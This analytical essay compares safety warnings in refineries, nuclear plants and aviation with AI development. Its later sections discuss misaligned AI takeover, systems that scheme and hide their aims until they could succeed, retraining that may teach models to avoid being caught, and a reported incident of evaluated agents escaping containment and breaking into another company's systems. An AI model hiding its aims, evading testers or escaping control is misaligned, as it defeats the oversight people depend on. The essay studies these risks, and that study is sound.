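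Ideally, we would have a study of ignored warnings that did not lead to disaster. BP's other American refineries offer a rough substitute. The Baker Panel found serious deviations from safe practice, and apparent complacency about them, at all five of BP's American refineries, including Texas City. In 2005 the small refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had 99 leaks, more than five times as many as any of the other three outside Texas. None of these four refineries had a disaster on the scale of Texas City. Even at Texas City, about 1,500 leaks in three years did not lead to one. Five refineries are too few to estimate how often such warnings lead to disaster, but most clearly do not, which is partly why they are easy to ignore.

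Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. They take this as a sign that it comes with managing risk under competitive pressure. They may be right, but if this drift is so common and disasters are rare, most organisations that drift never have a disaster. That weakens the case for using drift to predict disasters, and it means investigators should expect to find drift wherever they look.

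Hindsight makes matters worse. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who also learned how it had ended rated that ending as more likely than others did, and they tended to believe they would have expected it anyway. This is hindsight bias, and it can affect anyone who reads the Texas City file. The rise in leaks looks damning now. In early 2005 it sat beside a record low injury rate, a large fall in overdue valve inspections and a 33 percent increase in maintenance spending. (Much of that money, it turned out, went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.)

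A partial protection is to give more weight to warnings that were written down beforehand and named the part that later failed. The engineers' objection to launching *Challenger* clearly meets both conditions, as do the unfinished review of the blowdown system and the proposal to connect it to a flare. The plan's prediction of a death within 18 months did not name a part, and a fatal fall from a ladder would have made it look just as prescient.

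By the same standard, Kroll and colleagues go too far when they write that closer examination of such catastrophes shows that people knew the risks and failed to act. This is true of many of the disasters they discuss, but before we could learn much from it about which warnings to act on, they would need to know how many other known risks people did not act on without harm resulting.

### The comparison with AI developers

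Both 2026 papers apply these disasters to AI. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies may drift towards failure however capable their systems become, and that they can complete every safety procedure and still drift. They match four mechanisms from the older cases with conditions in AI development:

| Mechanism | Older case | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | *Challenger*'s slipping schedule | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
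| Reassurance from past success | Flights that survived O-ring damage | Models that pass their tests and cause no catastrophe after release |
| Safety information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Informal workarounds at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers who resigned, saying that products came first |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing staff certifying for the FAA | Developers who write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

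The match on oversight is the best supported, because outsiders can check it by reading the policies. The claim about pressure has much weaker support. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to the shift at NASA. Of the four works they cite for this, three appeared between 2014 and 2018: a book about superintelligence, a mathematical model of an AI race and a paper on the rhetoric of such races. None of these could document how companies decide to release models today. The claim about NASA rests on detailed evidence about particular meetings.

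The paper's most concrete AI example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. This was certainly a deviation, but whether it is becoming normal depends on what OpenAI's staff did afterwards and whether they now treat a smaller escape as routine. The paper has no evidence on this. OpenAI published an account of the incident, which is at least as consistent with learning as with drift. The people who resigned gave first-hand testimony, but they may not be representative, because the people most alarmed by a company are also the most likely to leave.

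Barkett and colleagues concede most of this. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that AI companies are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. They also note that an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. They propose, but do not carry out, a test that would not require waiting for a disaster. Researchers could collect successive versions of the companies' safety policies and check what preceded each change. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but follow rivals' releases and become more permissive if standards are drifting.

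Kroll and colleagues argue more narrowly that a high AUC (a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories) doesn't make the hospital or vehicle that uses the model safe. They reject questions about risk "from AI" itself and from hypothetical future systems, so they do not address whether we can learn anything about large cases of misalignment from small ones.

Within those limits, some of their comparisons rest on good evidence. In one American case, developers built a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice it in the measure they chose. People in the shuttle case also missed a problem of the kind they were looking for.

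Other comparisons are only assertions. Kroll and colleagues compare the 737 MAX to AI companies in which safety reviewers have no veto and "shipping beats mitigation", but they name no such company and cite no evidence for the comparison. It may well be accurate. Readers can use it to decide what to look for inside an AI company, but someone would still have to check whether it holds.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a case in which software companies do act on small failures. In site reliability engineering, a discipline common at large technology firms, managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have. A target of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up its allowance, engineers have grounds to delay new launches, and managers who override them face consequences within the company. This directly counters normalisation,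 because the limit stays the same even when nothing terrible happens. It works for outages, which are frequent, obvious and expensive for the firm. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure will have to come from outside, for example from regulators.

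## Programmes that learn from near misses

Investigators usually recognise the warnings after a disaster, but some industries try to recognise them sooner by sorting small events according to what they could have become. They look for precursors, which are events that complete part of a known path to a catastrophe. The main fault of incident counts is that they give the same weight to a reactor losing its outside power, which is a step towards a meltdown, and a visitor tripping in the car park. If the sorting works, it corrects this fault.

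### Scoring events at nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. The programme looks for events that could lead to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. Federal law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and NRC inspectors work permanently at every site. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers compliance with the reporting rules "virtually absolute". Compliance is clearly lower for workplace injury records.

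According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory first discard about 85 percent of the reports. For each event that still looks serious after a second check, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant where it happened. The model consists of branching diagrams that each start with a fault, such as a loss of outside power, and split at every safety system according to whether that system works. Some branches end in core damage. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and allows for repairs the crew could have made. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

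In February 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them, and operators took nearly two and a half hours to close the breaker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the probability that such an event would lead to core damage at about 2 in 1,000.

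Invented figures, chosen to match that score, show why one breaker matters so much. Suppose a loss of outside power damages the core only if both generators fail and the crew then fails to restore power in time. If each generator fails 1 time in 50 and the crew fails 1 time in 10, a loss of outside power would lead to core damage once in 25,000 times. With one generator already out, the chance is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500.

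Sometimes a plant runs with a hidden fault and nothing happens. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The scores cover an enormous range:

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to control cables | 4 in 10 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: an instrument failure let the steam generators boil dry | 3 in 10 |
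| Davis-Besse, 2002: nozzles cracked and the reactor lid corroded | 6 in 1,000 |
| Catawba 2, 1996: a storm cut outside power and a breaker stuck | 2 in 1,000 |
| South Texas 1, 2024: a relief valve failed to open | 3 in 1,000,000 |

An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in a thousand. For events that shut down a reactor, the NRC sets a higher threshold at some plants to exclude routine shutdowns. One odd result in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) is that a transformer fire at the Waterford plant that scored 6 in a million did not count, although the South Texas valve, with half that score, did.

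The most famous precursor predates the programme. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators failed to recognise it. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there also missed it, and part of the core melted. The NRC's *Retrospective PRA*, a training lecture, uses the two events to show how scoring could give early warning. Analysts scored the Davis-Besse event at 7 in 100 around 1982, but with current models the score is about 1 in 1,000. Either score would have made it a significant precursor, despite the seventyfold difference.

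### Whether the totals match real accidents

Weighting precursors by how dangerous they were reverses the apparent trend in safety. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and 58 for 1980 and 1981 alone, so the annual rate almost doubled after Three Mile Island. But the later events were much less dangerous, and the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years to 0.16. Sattison attributes this partly to more reliable systems and added protection. The NRC was ordering many changes at the time in response to the accident. The largest improvement in the record therefore followed a catastrophe, and the earlier near miss at Davis-Besse had not been enough to produce it.

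Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk. That makes the total nearly as vulnerable to chance as a count of accidents. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* records one event scoring at least 1 in 10,000 between 2003 and 2009 and seven between 2010 and 2012, a statistically significant rise. There were only two from 2015 to 2024. The NRC may have fixed something, or the cluster from 2010 to 2012 may have been bad luck.

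Analysts turn the scores into an accident rate by adding them up and dividing by the total number of years the reactors have run. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues did this for American reactors from 1980 onwards and got about 0.6 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Over the 3,440 reactor-years in their data, that rate predicts 0.2 accidents, and none happened. This is a weak test, because by the 3/n rule, no accidents in that many reactor-years would also be compatible with a rate almost fifteen times as high.

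The sum can also count the same danger more than once, a problem that Wheatley and colleagues want a stricter definition of precursors to solve. The imaginary chemical plant from earlier shows how. It had 500 gas releases in fifty years and three barriers, which failed one time in five, one in ten and one in ten. If analysts treat whatever failed as failed and give everything else its usual chance of failing, the scores come out like this:

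| What failed | Releases | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 1/500 | 0.8 |
| Detector | 90 | 1/100 | 0.9 |
| Detector and valve | 9 | 1/10 | 0.9 |
| All three barriers | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| All releases | 500 | | 3.6 |

The plant had one explosion, as expected, but the scores add up to 3.6. Each failure raises an event's score, but a barrier that worked does not lower it. Paths missing from the model lower the total by an unknown amount. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which events deserve attention than for calculating how safe reactors are.

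### Fractions of a plane crash

Airlines have enough history to score events without a model. Barnett's *Airlines as Baseball Players* borrows a method that the Oakland Athletics baseball team used to judge players by how similar plays usually turn out. An event's full-crash equivalent is the share of passengers it kills, so a crash with no survivors scores 1 and one that kills a tenth of the passengers scores 0.1. Barnett replaces the event's actual score with the average score for very similar past events.

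Suppose that 2 percent of the most serious runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, have ended in collisions that killed airline passengers. Suppose also that these collisions involved an average of one airliner each and killed half the passengers on board. Each incursion then scores 2% × 50%, or 0.01. A year with seven such incursions and no deaths scores 0.07, the same as one crash that killed 7 percent of the passengers on board.

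Barnett and three students applied this to about 5,000 American incidents and accidents from 1994 to 2008:

| Year | Actual death risk per flight | Adjusted death risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

Judged by deaths alone, flying was twenty times as safe in 1999 as in 1995. The adjusted figures suggest that 1999 was just a lucky year, and the return of deaths by 2003 is consistent with this. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the adjusted figure, because Barnett did not test whether it predicts later deaths better than the raw one.

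*Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) compared safety measures from 1987 to 2006 and found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per departure and passengers' death risk. With only twenty years of data, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. Barnett also describes an Air Canada jet that ran out of fuel in 1983 and landed on an abandoned airstrip without any deaths. Accident counts give that landing the same weight as a crash that killed everyone. Its full-crash equivalent would depend on how often airliners that run out of fuel land safely.

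Analysts have to decide which events are similar, and their choice can greatly change the estimated risk. From 1994 to 2007 there were 199 runway incursions in the most serious category and 1,449 in the next two, and three incursions were fatal. The estimated chance that an incursion in the most serious category is fatal is about 1.5 percent if analysts assign all the danger to that category, but 0.18 percent if they treat all three categories as equally dangerous.

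Near midair collisions are even harder to score. Scheduled American airliners had 65 critical near collisions between 1994 and 2008 but no actual ones, so a score based on their own history would be zero for each near collision. Barnett asks whether anyone seriously believes that the risk is zero, but he sees major problems with picking any other number. A method that relies on past outcomes can't score a step towards a disaster that has never happened, but the NRC's method can if its model includes that disaster.

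### Confidential reports and safer flights

Both scoring systems work only if someone reports the event. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who had not heard about it, made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

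American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts warn the industry about hazards they find in the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is.

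Flying has become far safer since then. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one per 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017. From 2018 to 2022, it was one per 13.7 million, which made flying about 39 times safer than in the first period.

Confidential reporting doesn't explain all of this improvement. In the figures Barnett published in 2007, the death risk on domestic jet flights in rich countries fell from 1 in 1 million in the 1960s to 1 in 3 million in the 1970s, and most of those years came before the American system opened. The risk on flights within the developing world, where such systems generally came later, fell twentyfold between the 1960s and 2000 to 2006. Aircraft also changed. The Dulles crash, which led to the reporting system, also led American regulators to require airliners to carry a device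 that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The device prevents such crashes even if nobody reports a hazard. Fire-retardant cabins and better collision warnings came later. No experiment compared airlines with and without reporting, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Reporting very likely helped, since a shared warning might well have saved the TWA flight.

### Process safety tiers and high-energy hazards

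The chemical industry developed its version in response to the Texas City explosion. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* describes how the board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the oil workers' union develop a standard for process safety indicators. This led to API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010 and in its third edition by 2021. It divides the process safety pyramid into four tiers, from major incidents at the top (Tier 1) to poor operating discipline at the bottom (Tier 4). Keim, testifying for the API, gave overdue safety repairs, training and emergency drills as examples of what companies might track in Tier 4.

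ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* reports that the standard, at its launch, counted incidents and working hours for contractors, such as those killed at Texas City. Older indicators had generally left contractors out.

Evidence that the lower tiers predict the upper ones is scarce. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (Azizi, 2016) claims only that more frequent small events "might be an indicator" of a larger one, although it promises readers a "crystal ball". Outsiders would find this claim hard to check, because API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting but intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each plant, and companies choose their own Tier 4 measures. An overfilled tower that leaks nothing, which was the most relevant warning at Texas City, would therefore stay in the plant's private records.

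Sorting by potential severity is also used in ordinary workplaces. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) propose a measure of safety that doesn't require anything to go wrong. An observer visits a crew and calculates the share of its high-energy hazards (those above 1,500 joules) that have a direct control.

In their example, a crew uses a crane to lower a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards, including the hanging load, nearby traffic and power lines. There are also six minor hazards, such as insects and uneven ground. Five of the nine high-energy hazards have direct controls, so the crew scores 56 percent. The other four need solid barricades that nobody has put up, which a clean injury record would not have shown.

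The best validation so far is the 2026 study by Hallowell's group, which linked higher scores to lower rates of serious injury and death. The energy threshold is still crude. A two-kilogram wrench that falls 20 metres lands with about 390 joules, an energy level that usually causes only first-aid injuries, but it could easily kill someone it hits on the head. The measure is better than injury counts for preventing individual deaths, but it doesn't measure catastrophic risk. A single worker's fall can exceed 1,500 joules, so the measure doesn't separate hazards that could kill one person from those that could kill a hundred.

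### What the programmes depend on

All these programmes work only where people already know how the disaster would unfold. The NRC's first models covered four starting faults, and analysts had to build new diagrams for events that didn't fit. As late as 1990, analysts scored 28 precursors but set aside 53 other potentially significant events, mostly because they were impractical to analyse. By 1997 no such events remained, but that took almost two decades of work on a technology whose basic design had hardly changed.

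A single plant could not learn this way because it would have too few precursors. The two reactors at South Texas had one between them before 2024 and then three in that year. Useful patterns appear only when analysts pool data from more than ninety reactors, or millions of flights, that are similar enough for one crew's problems to be relevant to another.

The failures also have to leave investigators with evidence and time to study it. After the breaker stuck at Catawba, the NRC had an intact reactor, a crew who could explain what they had done, and time to work out what else might have failed. If the first stuck breaker at any reactor had led straight to a meltdown, the NRC would have had no precursors to score.

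Both strict and lenient programmes can produce honest reports. The NRC relies on legal duties, resident inspectors and severe penalties, while NASA relies on confidentiality and leniency. Both have gaps. For instance, nuclear plants usually don't have to report when one of several duplicate safety systems fails, so an analyst may not find out that two such failures overlapped.

Finally, a warning is useful only if people can act on it before the next event. Six weeks was too short for word of United's near miss to reach TWA. The lesson of Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island either, although eighteen months should have been enough. The response was better in 2012. That January, a fault at the Byron plant in Illinois cut power to safety equipment in a way that the automatic systems did not handle, and operators had to connect the emergency supply themselves. The event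 scored 1 in 10,000. The NRC issued a bulletin about the design weakness that same year, so other plants could look for it. We would expect this if the prevention claim were true, though nobody can show that the bulletin prevented a meltdown.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded the plant's emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

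Wheatley and colleagues also used precursors to estimate core-damage rates in Japan, Korea and India. Excluding the events of March 2011, they estimated about 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, or 0.4 expected accidents over the whole history of those countries' reactors. At that rate, there was roughly a one in three chance of at least one accident, so a single meltdown would not have discredited the estimate. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and the chance of three or more accidents was below 1 in 100 if reactors failed independently. Including the Fukushima events raises the estimate almost tenfold.

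These figures are rough because Wheatley and colleagues had to convert international severity ratings into probabilities for events outside the United States, and did so seven years after the accident. Still, they suggest where the method failed. Precursors such as stuck valves and failed pumps gave a tolerable estimate of how often one reactor gets into trouble, but very little information about a wave that could disable the backup power of several reactors at once. Near misses would likewise not have revealed the power cut that disabled all ten layers of protection in the earlier example.

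The tsunami also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. One of its four outside power lines survived, and the crew managed to keep the reactors under control. Wheatley and colleagues call this a true near miss. It would have been an excellent warning had it come earlier, but it happened on the same day as the catastrophe.

They also write that every major nuclear accident had a forerunner. One possible forerunner is a storm in December 1999 that flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. The American programme, which covers only events in the United States, would not have scored it.

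Even in the United States, the NRC's models failed to capture 30 percent of precursors between 2000 and 2010, according to an agency finding cited by Wheatley and colleagues. In August 2011, five months after Fukushima, an earthquake in Virginia cut off outside power to both reactors at North Anna while a backup pump was out of service for testing, and one of the diesel generators then failed. There was no flood, and operators kept the reactors cool. The event scored 3 in 10,000. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020. In July 2024, most of the models still did not cover fires or floods that start inside the plant.

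## Arguments about AI failures that cannot be survived

After Three Mile Island and Fukushima, engineers could study what had gone wrong and change other reactors. Some AI researchers fear an accident that would leave nobody to study it. In the version they discuss most, a misaligned AI system becomes capable enough to take control of the world from people, and does so. The "first critical try" is the first situation in which people could not recover from a failure. Everything developers know when they reach it will come from weaker systems, and researchers disagree about how much of that knowledge will still apply.

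### The case for learning from each system in turn

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems one after another, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using what goes wrong with one to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, existing systems were useful mainly for practice, so in 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. The company now expects continuous progress, so it argues that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system".

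This is the method claim, which depends on the next system being similar to the current one. OpenAI acknowledges this condition and calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Some critics say that present-day fixes cannot scale to superintelligence. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025) replies that "the history of safety engineering is incremental". Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. But aviation had decades to learn because it survived every crash. Kasirzadeh grants that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges" and claims only that the same logic could guide standards for AI.

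In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan trace both present harms and the risk of extinction to developers who can't make AI systems behave exactly as intended, and to companies that release systems without enough checks. One of their examples is the hospital program that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. If they are right, work on either cause would reduce both kinds of harm, as the prevention claim requires. They add that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

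Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, predicts in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that there will be "more accidents and harmful outcomes" long before any AI system could kill everyone. He doesn't think these warnings guarantee a good result. He believes that current alignment methods will not scale and that people might explain away one failure after another. If so, he writes, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than having had only one.

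### The gap between before and after

The book Barak was discussing is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had already made its central argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought people could probably learn to align a superintelligence if they had a century and unlimited retries, as scientists often do. But he thought the first serious failure would kill everyone.

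*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into a period when an AI system is "not powerful enough to kill us all" and can't resist correction, and a later period when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Developers have to do all their testing in the first period and rely on the results in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would be a good dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job.

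Barak answered in the discussion below his review that there would be many Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and another might run a real town. The last could come as a surprise, he argued, only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

Yudkowsky replied that continuous progress between the two periods "does not change the need to generalize across them". He seems right, but we can't infer from it how likely the lessons are to fail. Another participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ somewhat between a test and actual use, but the differences matter only if they affect the result.

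There are four reasons to think they might. The failure would be irreversible, more capable systems may fail in new ways, a system may behave well only while it is weak, and developers may run out of time. Each reason affects a different part of the model of accidents, in which cause k produces r_k events a year, each with a chance s_k of becoming a catastrophe.

### No second attempt

Irreversibility removes the repairs that people make after a catastrophe, but it does not change r_k or s_k. Losing those repairs is serious, because the largest fall in estimated risk in the American nuclear record came after Three Mile Island.

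Irreversibility alone is not a reason for alarm, though, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in less dangerous but similar enough situations, as they did for the moon landing. Carlsmith notes that researchers can still learn from failures short of extinction, such as an AI takeover attempt that is caught.

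Irreversibility therefore does not refute any of the three claims, because a small failure is just as informative whether or not a large one can be survived. But the lessons have to be much more reliable and work repeatedly. One participant in the discussion of Barak's review compared the problem to a repeated game that people can lose only once. If developers have a 98 percent chance of getting each generation of dangerous systems right, the chance of at least one fatal failure over ten generations is about 18 percent.

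### Failures that weaker systems don't have

A more capable system can introduce new causes of failure, like the new chemical at the imaginary plant. For these causes, r_k was zero in every earlier record, and s_k may be high from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes two versions of this problem in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). In the "lab mice problem", today's systems are too simple to show the behaviour that researchers need to study, such as skilled deception, just as mice are poor stand-ins for human patients. In the "first contact problem", future systems are so far beyond people that nobody has relevant experience, as if people were preparing to meet aliens.

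Old causes of failure can also become more dangerous. Suppose a weak system has aims slightly different from people's, but it does mostly useful work and its owners are satisfied. A later system with exactly the same difference, but enough power to take over, might pursue those aims at everyone's expense. In that case, the training method has carried over perfectly, but the result is still a catastrophe because s_k has risen.

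New causes of failure weaken the prediction claim most. They weaken the prevention claim to the extent that they are separate from the old causes. If Brauner and Chan are right that many failures share deeper causes, some earlier repairs will still help prevent new failures.

Barak answers that new abilities arrive in stages. An AI system might first match a top human hacker, then a top team, and later a powerful state, and its failures at each stage would help people prepare for the next. He describes the task as learning from the first n problems to solve problem n + 1, which he considers much easier than preparing for an AI capable of world domination after experience only with chatbots.

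A recent case at OpenAI offers some support to both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

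This case is evidence against the prediction claim, because the system passed tests based on earlier systems and still failed in new ways. It fits the method claim better, because the new failures were mild enough for OpenAI to study and respond to. But failures that are catastrophic from the start would never lead to a report like this one, so this case is not evidence of how common they will be.

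The dispute is partly about what increases as AI systems improve. Barak expects the harm from failures to grow exponentially, so each year's worst accident would usually be worse than the previous year's. Another participant thought that with current methods, failures are better seen as "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". On that view, the chance of a takeover might rise from zero to 1 percent a year and then to 10 percent, while the accidents that happen stay small. Progress would be continuous in both cases, but people would have a series of growing disasters to learn from only if Barak is right.

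Some AI failures have been visible so far. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many people dismissed the idea of a sudden AI takeover because they expected warning signs first, such as AI agents "breaking out of containment" and conspiring to hack websites. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much like these examples. It fits Barak's expectation of warnings, but it doesn't show whether people will act on them.

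### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

The model so far has assumed that r_k doesn't depend on s_k. This is reasonable for a corroded pipe, which leaks whether or not an inspector is present. But a misaligned AI system that understands its situation might behave well whenever it expects to be caught and corrected, and act on its real aims only once it could succeed. For this cause, r_k would stay near zero while s_k was low, and rise when s_k was close to 1. The first accident of this kind would be the catastrophe, so there would be no minor accidents to form the base of Heinrich's triangle.

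Karnofsky distinguishes two difficulties in judging whether an AI system will behave well. In the "Lance Armstrong problem", testers may have trouble telling a system that behaves well from one that only appears to. The name refers to the cyclist, who seemed clean because he hid his doping well. In the "King Lear problem", a system could be sincerely well behaved under human control and still behave differently without it. Lear had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they had power over him, but he had seen them only while he was king.

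In Karnofsky's story, a company trains its models against every kind of misbehaviour it finds. An employee points to a chart showing that concerning incidents fall sharply as models become more powerful, and expects the next model to have almost none. A colleague replies that the models may be getting better at not being caught.

The chart can't show whether this argument is right. Suppose 100 models misbehave and the company retrains all of them. Recorded incidents fall to zero whether the training fixes 90 and teaches 10 to hide their misbehavior, or fixes 10 and teaches 90 to hide it. We then can't tell from a low rate of minor accidents which happened, so the prediction claim fails. The prevention claim also fails for the models that learned to hide their misbehavior, because the training stopped their minor accidents without removing the cause.

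Barak co-wrote a study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. One of his co-authors told him they expected that, as models get better at recognising tests, observed misbehaviour will "go to 0, and it will seem like progress".

This also complicates rules about when to release a model. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the company's post on safety favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a system hides its aims, that evidence will be missing when it is most needed. NASA's engineers faced a similar burden of proof before the *Challenger* disaster.

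A participant in the discussion of Barak's review gave the example of a system whose chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it thinks the chance is 23 percent. For 22 days it looks safe. If testers could make it overestimate its chance by five points, it would try on day 18, with a real chance of 18 percent. The testers would learn something important, but only by taking that risk of losing everything. They would then have to change the system so that it never tried, and the participant had no idea how.

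Barak replied that several companies would make these systems, that there would be many copies of each, and that some would probably slip up and be caught. How much this helps depends on whether they slip up independently. If each of 1,000 systems has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing itself, the probability that at least one does is 63 percent. If they are all copies that reason in the same way, the probability could be as low as 0.1 percent. Copies of a single model are like layers of protection that share a power supply, so models with different designs and training would probably give better warning.

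Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described a harder version of the problem, in which systems above one level of ability can reliably hide their aims and systems above a much higher level can take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the systems below the first level, which may differ in important ways from the ones that hide successfully. Barak agreed that such scheming is among the hardest things to study, but still expected to learn useful things from current models, perhaps including that the problem gets worse with scale.

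This is the one difficulty with no good parallel in refineries or reactors. It requires a system to have unintended long-term aims and to be very good at concealing them. Current systems that misbehave openly clearly lack at least one of these traits, which is mildly reassuring about those systems but less so about systems that never misbehave.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

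One way round the problem is to look inside the system instead of counting its incidents. Karnofsky calls this "digital neuroscience", and it resembles giving an engineer a pressure gauge that the plant's controller cannot adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of how an AI system thinks could, in principle, predict what it would do with real power. They object that the theory would be untested in the conditions that matter, and that the system's mind would probably change as it became more capable. Researchers can at least study systems that are still safe, and several experiments have tested how far good behaviour in such systems extends beyond training.

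### Too little time for repairs

Lessons that would apply to the next system are useless if nobody has time to use them. United's warning about the approach to Dulles, for example, was correct but did not reach TWA in time. In the model, this corresponds to r_k and s_k changing faster than people can find and remove the causes. Lack of time mainly weakens the method claim, because learning by trial and error takes several trials.

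Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous but expected it to be very fast. He doubted that any AI system would take over its developer's data centre and be caught before another one succeeded for good. If there were several such incidents, he wrote, people would have several opportunities to learn how to control these systems.

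The growing harms Barak describes would help people prevent a catastrophe only if they came in enough stages. Suppose the worst AI accident of one year kills ten people, and the worst accident of each later year kills ten times as many as the year before. Eight more accidents would follow before one big enough to kill everyone on Earth, and the first few would leave people time to respond. If the toll instead grew a thousandfold each year, only two more would come first, killing ten thousand and ten million people.

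Developers could gain time by slowing down, but that would help only if they had useful work to do with it. If a system hides its aims, learning to read its internal workings might help, but spending another year training away visible misbehaviour wouldn't.

### Which critical tries could be avoided

Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a first critical try. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. He separates four types:

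| Type of advantage | What could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | Several agents that are able to work together and choose to | Harder, but people could prevent or delay it |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power at around the same time, without coordinating | Harder still |
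| Long-term correlation | Many agents seeking power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term type |

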